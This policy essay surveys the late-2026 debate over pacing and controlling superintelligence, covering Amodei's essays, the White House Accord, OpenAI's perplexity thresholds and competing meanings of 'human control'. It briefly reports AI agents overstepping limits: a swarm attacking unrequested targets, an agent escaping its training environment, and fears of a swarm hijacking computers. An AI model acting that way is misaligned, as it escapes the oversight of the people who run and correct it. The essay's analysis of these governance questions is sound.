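On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) urged AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI and because a swarm of agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers.

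He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He therefore thought companies should build very powerful AI, and his proposals concerned how fast they should go and who should check on them. He made a partial exception for recursive self-improvement, which he thought companies should pursue "very carefully, if at all".

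Amodei also explained why he now wanted more time when he had seen little point in a pause in 2023. He argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. This is a reasonable argument about safety research, but he also valued extra time for public deliberation, which would have been useful in 2023 too.

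In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expected great benefits from it, and believed that companies could build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he wrote, "we would stop". He outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and wider pacing of the most advanced AI.

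Amodei's case for building therefore depends heavily on the belief that it can be done safely. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this belief instead of arguing for it.

The claim that a pause is infeasible also counts against Amodei's own plan, because a global slowdown, like a global pause, needs an agreement with China and a way to check compliance. The White House has taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline is much less than a verified agreement on speed. A slowdown by democratic countries alone is more realistic, because they could slow down for as long as their lead lasted.

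Two days after the September essay, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of some of the largest AI companies supported the call for a slowdown. ABC News (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* that the industry was divided.

### The White House Accord

President Trump, who opposed a slowdown, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of leading AI companies on 29 September. The companies agreed to voluntary standards, including independent audits and protections against AI gaining unintended access to computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety and supported building data centres quickly.

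*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. But the "morally binding" accord left room for later federal legislation, according to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal).

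The accord covers only how companies should build AI, on the assumption that they will. Like Amodei's plan, it includes outside checks, but audits and a board do not by themselves slow development.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If officials follow this usage, it will be hard for them to discuss whether superintelligence should exist, because the same term will cover everything from spam filters to the systems that campaigners want to ban. This effect may be accidental, since Trump objected to the word "artificial".

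### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic went public, a group of critics released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it "could concentrate power and escape human control", and of weakening its safety pledges. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

The Center for AI Safety led the effort, and more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). In a press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center complained that the company's "safety" branding did not match its conduct. The share sale still raised more than $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

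The statement proposes no policy, which allowed people with opposite views on superintelligence to sign it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to prevent superintelligence. Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the effective accelerationism movement, wants AI to advance faster. The statement's complaint about racing fits Soares's views, and its complaint that Anthropic lobbied for "self-serving regulation" fits Verdon's. The signatures are therefore good evidence of distrust of Anthropic, but not of support for a ban.

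### Should people hand decisions to AI?

On 25 November, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Supporters of this view argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. By the same logic, if AI could prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to let it do so would lead to deaths.

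This dispute is about what happens after someone has built superintelligence, so it is part of the "how" question. Most answers to who should control such systems are a company, a government or an international body, but the proposal in this dispute is that the systems themselves would control at least some decisions.

Mills quotes two rival executives as critics of this idea, though neither named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to "have the agency over the future".

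Not everyone who expects a handover wants one. Dean Ball, who had criticised the Statement on Superintelligence and now works for OpenAI, told Axios that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, but that only some of them thought it would be good. Elon Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors", but he supports technology to enhance the human brain so that people keep some advantage.

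Amodei replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and argued that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

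Anthropic's CEO opposed letting AI govern but was open to letting it do specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost of Axios' reporting. He added that it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to protect jobs or to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful AI by itself.

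The line between governing and doing a task is clear for writing laws and driving cars, but much less clear for some of Amodei's earlier examples. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Distributing resources is one of the main things governments do. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his previous remarks.

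But those remarks don't show that he wants humans to give up control in general either. He mentioned the economy as only one possibility and suggested that the AI's judgements could derive from human values. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

Meta and OpenAI also build AI that acts on its own, so when Wang and Altman oppose a handover, they can't mean that people will make every decision. In the remarks Mills quotes, neither man specifies which decisions people should keep.

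### OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence

Five days after the Axios report, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, quotes the two principles they proposed. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.

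Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. Their answer to whether anyone should build it is direct but conditional, since a company confident of keeping control can make the same promise and keep building. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

A limit on how far superintelligence exceeds people seems to imply that it will exceed them. The first threshold could still be low enough to prevent superintelligence for now, but Altman and Brockman did not propose a level. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they also did not explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

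They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads a text and estimates, at each point, how likely every possible next word or piece of a word is. Its perplexity over *N* pieces is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the piece that really came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in six, its perplexity falls to 6. Under the proposal, companies would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

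Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could manipulate it. He also argued that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity doesn't account for this later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

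Ivanov estimated how much this omission matters in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among downloadable models, those with the same perplexity still improved over time, at 52% of the speed of the best ones. At that rate, a year's progress would take about 1.9 years under a perplexity limit (1/0.52), with a statistical uncertainty range of 1.3 to 2.9 years. Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown a limit could achieve and is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' models.

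A perplexity limit alone would therefore slow AI down without achieving the stated aim of capping how smart it becomes. Pachocki wanted to combine perplexity with other measurements, and the cap would depend heavily on those.

Downes thinks the proposal amounts to "no limits". That is a fair description of the proposal as published, because nobody could yet violate it. But the principles could stop development if someone set a strict threshold and enforced it.

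### What "human control" means

Participants in these disputes used "human control" and similar phrases to mean at least four things. Two hypothetical cases show how much the meanings differ. In the first, a company owns a superintelligence that obeys its every instruction, including to shut down, and no law applies to it. In the second, a parliament votes to let a superintelligence run the country's hospitals, and can reverse the vote and switch the system off.

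| Meaning of human control | Obedient system owned by a company | Hospital system approved by parliament |
|---|---|---|
| People can switch the system off | In control | In control |
| Elected governments decide what it may do | Not in control | In control |
| People make the important decisions themselves | In control, but only the owners | Not in control |
| Nobody builds superintelligence | Ruled out | Ruled out |

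In his reply to Axios, Amodei relies on democratic oversight. Wang and Altman seem closer to wanting people to make the important decisions, though they said too little to be sure. Sanders and Casar would never allow superintelligence, because they want to stop companies from building machines that people cannot control.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, among other things, that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. This addresses whether people can correct or stop the system. Axios had reported on a different question, whether people should choose to hand over decisions. An AI that never resists could still end up making most decisions because people keep asking it to.

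Company self-restraint is one way to achieve control in any of the first three meanings. There is some evidence that companies do restrain themselves. OpenAI reports that in September it paused training and testing of its strongest models because one of its agents had escaped a closed training environment. But it also says the pause had "a real competitive cost" and argues that cautious companies will fall behind without shared rules, which is a reason to doubt that voluntary restraint would last.

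About 8 in 10 Americans told AP-NORC that it was important for the government to keep AI under human control, but they could have had any of these meanings of control in mind. So Trump, Amodei and Sanders could each cite that result in support of their own policy.

### Has the debate moved from whether to how?

The accord, the embedded evaluators and OpenAI's proposed thresholds all support the claim that it has. Each sets rules for AI that companies continue to develop, and each has the backing of people who can put it into practice, while Congress has passed no prohibition. Amodei said he entered the field thinking the question was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*".

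Campaigners' demands became stricter over time. In 2023 they asked for a six-month pause, and in 2025 for a prohibition until certain conditions were met. In 2026, legislators who shared their concerns introduced a bill for a permanent ban, which raises the question of whether to build superintelligence far more directly than a six-month pause did.

The claim is also wrong about where company leaders started, because they were already discussing how to control superintelligence in 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence*, published that year, OpenAI's leaders argued that people around the world should democratically decide the limits on AI systems, although the leaders didn't yet know how to arrange this. They also discussed "why we are building this technology at all", so they did not ignore the other question.

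Company leaders have become more willing to accept restraint in how they develop superintelligence, moving towards a slower and more conditional approach. Amodei saw little sense in slowing down in 2023 but asked for a slowdown in 2026. OpenAI's leaders now want limits on how smart superintelligence becomes.

Part of the debate over whether to build superintelligent AI now focuses on recursive self-improvement. Casar wants to ban it until people have better control, Amodei wants a speed limit to prevent its "full" form, and Kaplan wants to avoid it "without human oversight". Amodei's and Kaplan's positions would allow a great deal of AI involvement, since Claude already wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September. Casar's ban could be stricter, depending on how much of the work the law would reserve for people.

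The evidence therefore suggests that there are probably two separate debates, rather than one that changed its subject. Company leaders and the White House mostly discuss how to build advanced AI, while campaigners increasingly discuss whether to build superintelligence. The first debate could still crowd out the second if measures such as audits persuade legislators that a ban is unnecessary, but nobody has shown that this is happening.

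### When permission depends on proof of control

If nobody may build superintelligence until its developers prove that people can control it, then finding out how to control it also settles whether to build it. How well this describes a particular position depends on what happens under it while the evidence of control is unclear, and on who judges that evidence.

| Position | While the evidence is unclear | Who judges |
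|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Development continues | Companies, with outside auditors |
| Amodei | Development continues, but more slowly | Anthropic, for its promise to stop |
| Altman and Brockman | Companies stop at the next threshold | Not specified |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Nobody builds superintelligence | Scientists and the public |
| Sanders and Casar | Nobody builds superintelligence | Congress, which could repeal the ban |

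The merger describes Altman and Brockman's proposal and the Statement on Superintelligence best. Both make progress conditional on safety, which is why an OpenAI executive and a campaigner for prohibition can sound similar. But the Statement would prohibit everyone from going ahead until the condition is met, while OpenAI would start with an agreement among companies. If each company judged its own safeguards, the condition might never hold any of them back.

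Amodei's promise to stop reverses the burden of proof that a conditional prohibition would impose. Anthropic would continue unless it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, whereas the prohibition would stop developers unless they could show that it was possible. While researchers don't know the answer, Anthropic could continue under its promise but would have to stop under the prohibition.

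Some objections to superintelligence would remain even if it were proven controllable, because a system that perfectly obeyed its owner could still concentrate power or replace workers. For people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe and controllable, whether to build it depends largely on whether it can be controlled. This isn't true of the 30% in the 2025 Future of Life Institute survey who said nobody should ever develop it.

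### What is known about public discussion

This debate was almost entirely among executives, officials and campaigners, and their statements show little about what other people were discussing. Polls don't show this either, because they measure how people answer a pollster's questions, not what they bring up with friends or at public meetings.

Much of the leaders' debate seems not to have reached the public by late summer. Most people in Engagious' August groups had not heard of the Hugging Face incident, one of Amodei's two reasons for a slowdown. But the groups were small, and awareness may have grown after company leaders began talking about the incident in September. According to Mills, some AI leaders privately fear that talk of handing over decisions is feeding a public backlash, though their fears don't show what the public thinks.

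Bryson Gillette found that 58% of voters opposed companies building superintelligence, which shows that whether to build it was far from settled for the public in autumn 2026. The firm's two surveys asked different questions, so they don't show whether opposition had risen or fallen since 2025. To find out whether public discussion had changed, researchers would need to collect what people say without prompting, for example in online posts or at town meetings, and count how often they ask for a ban, for conditions or for rules.
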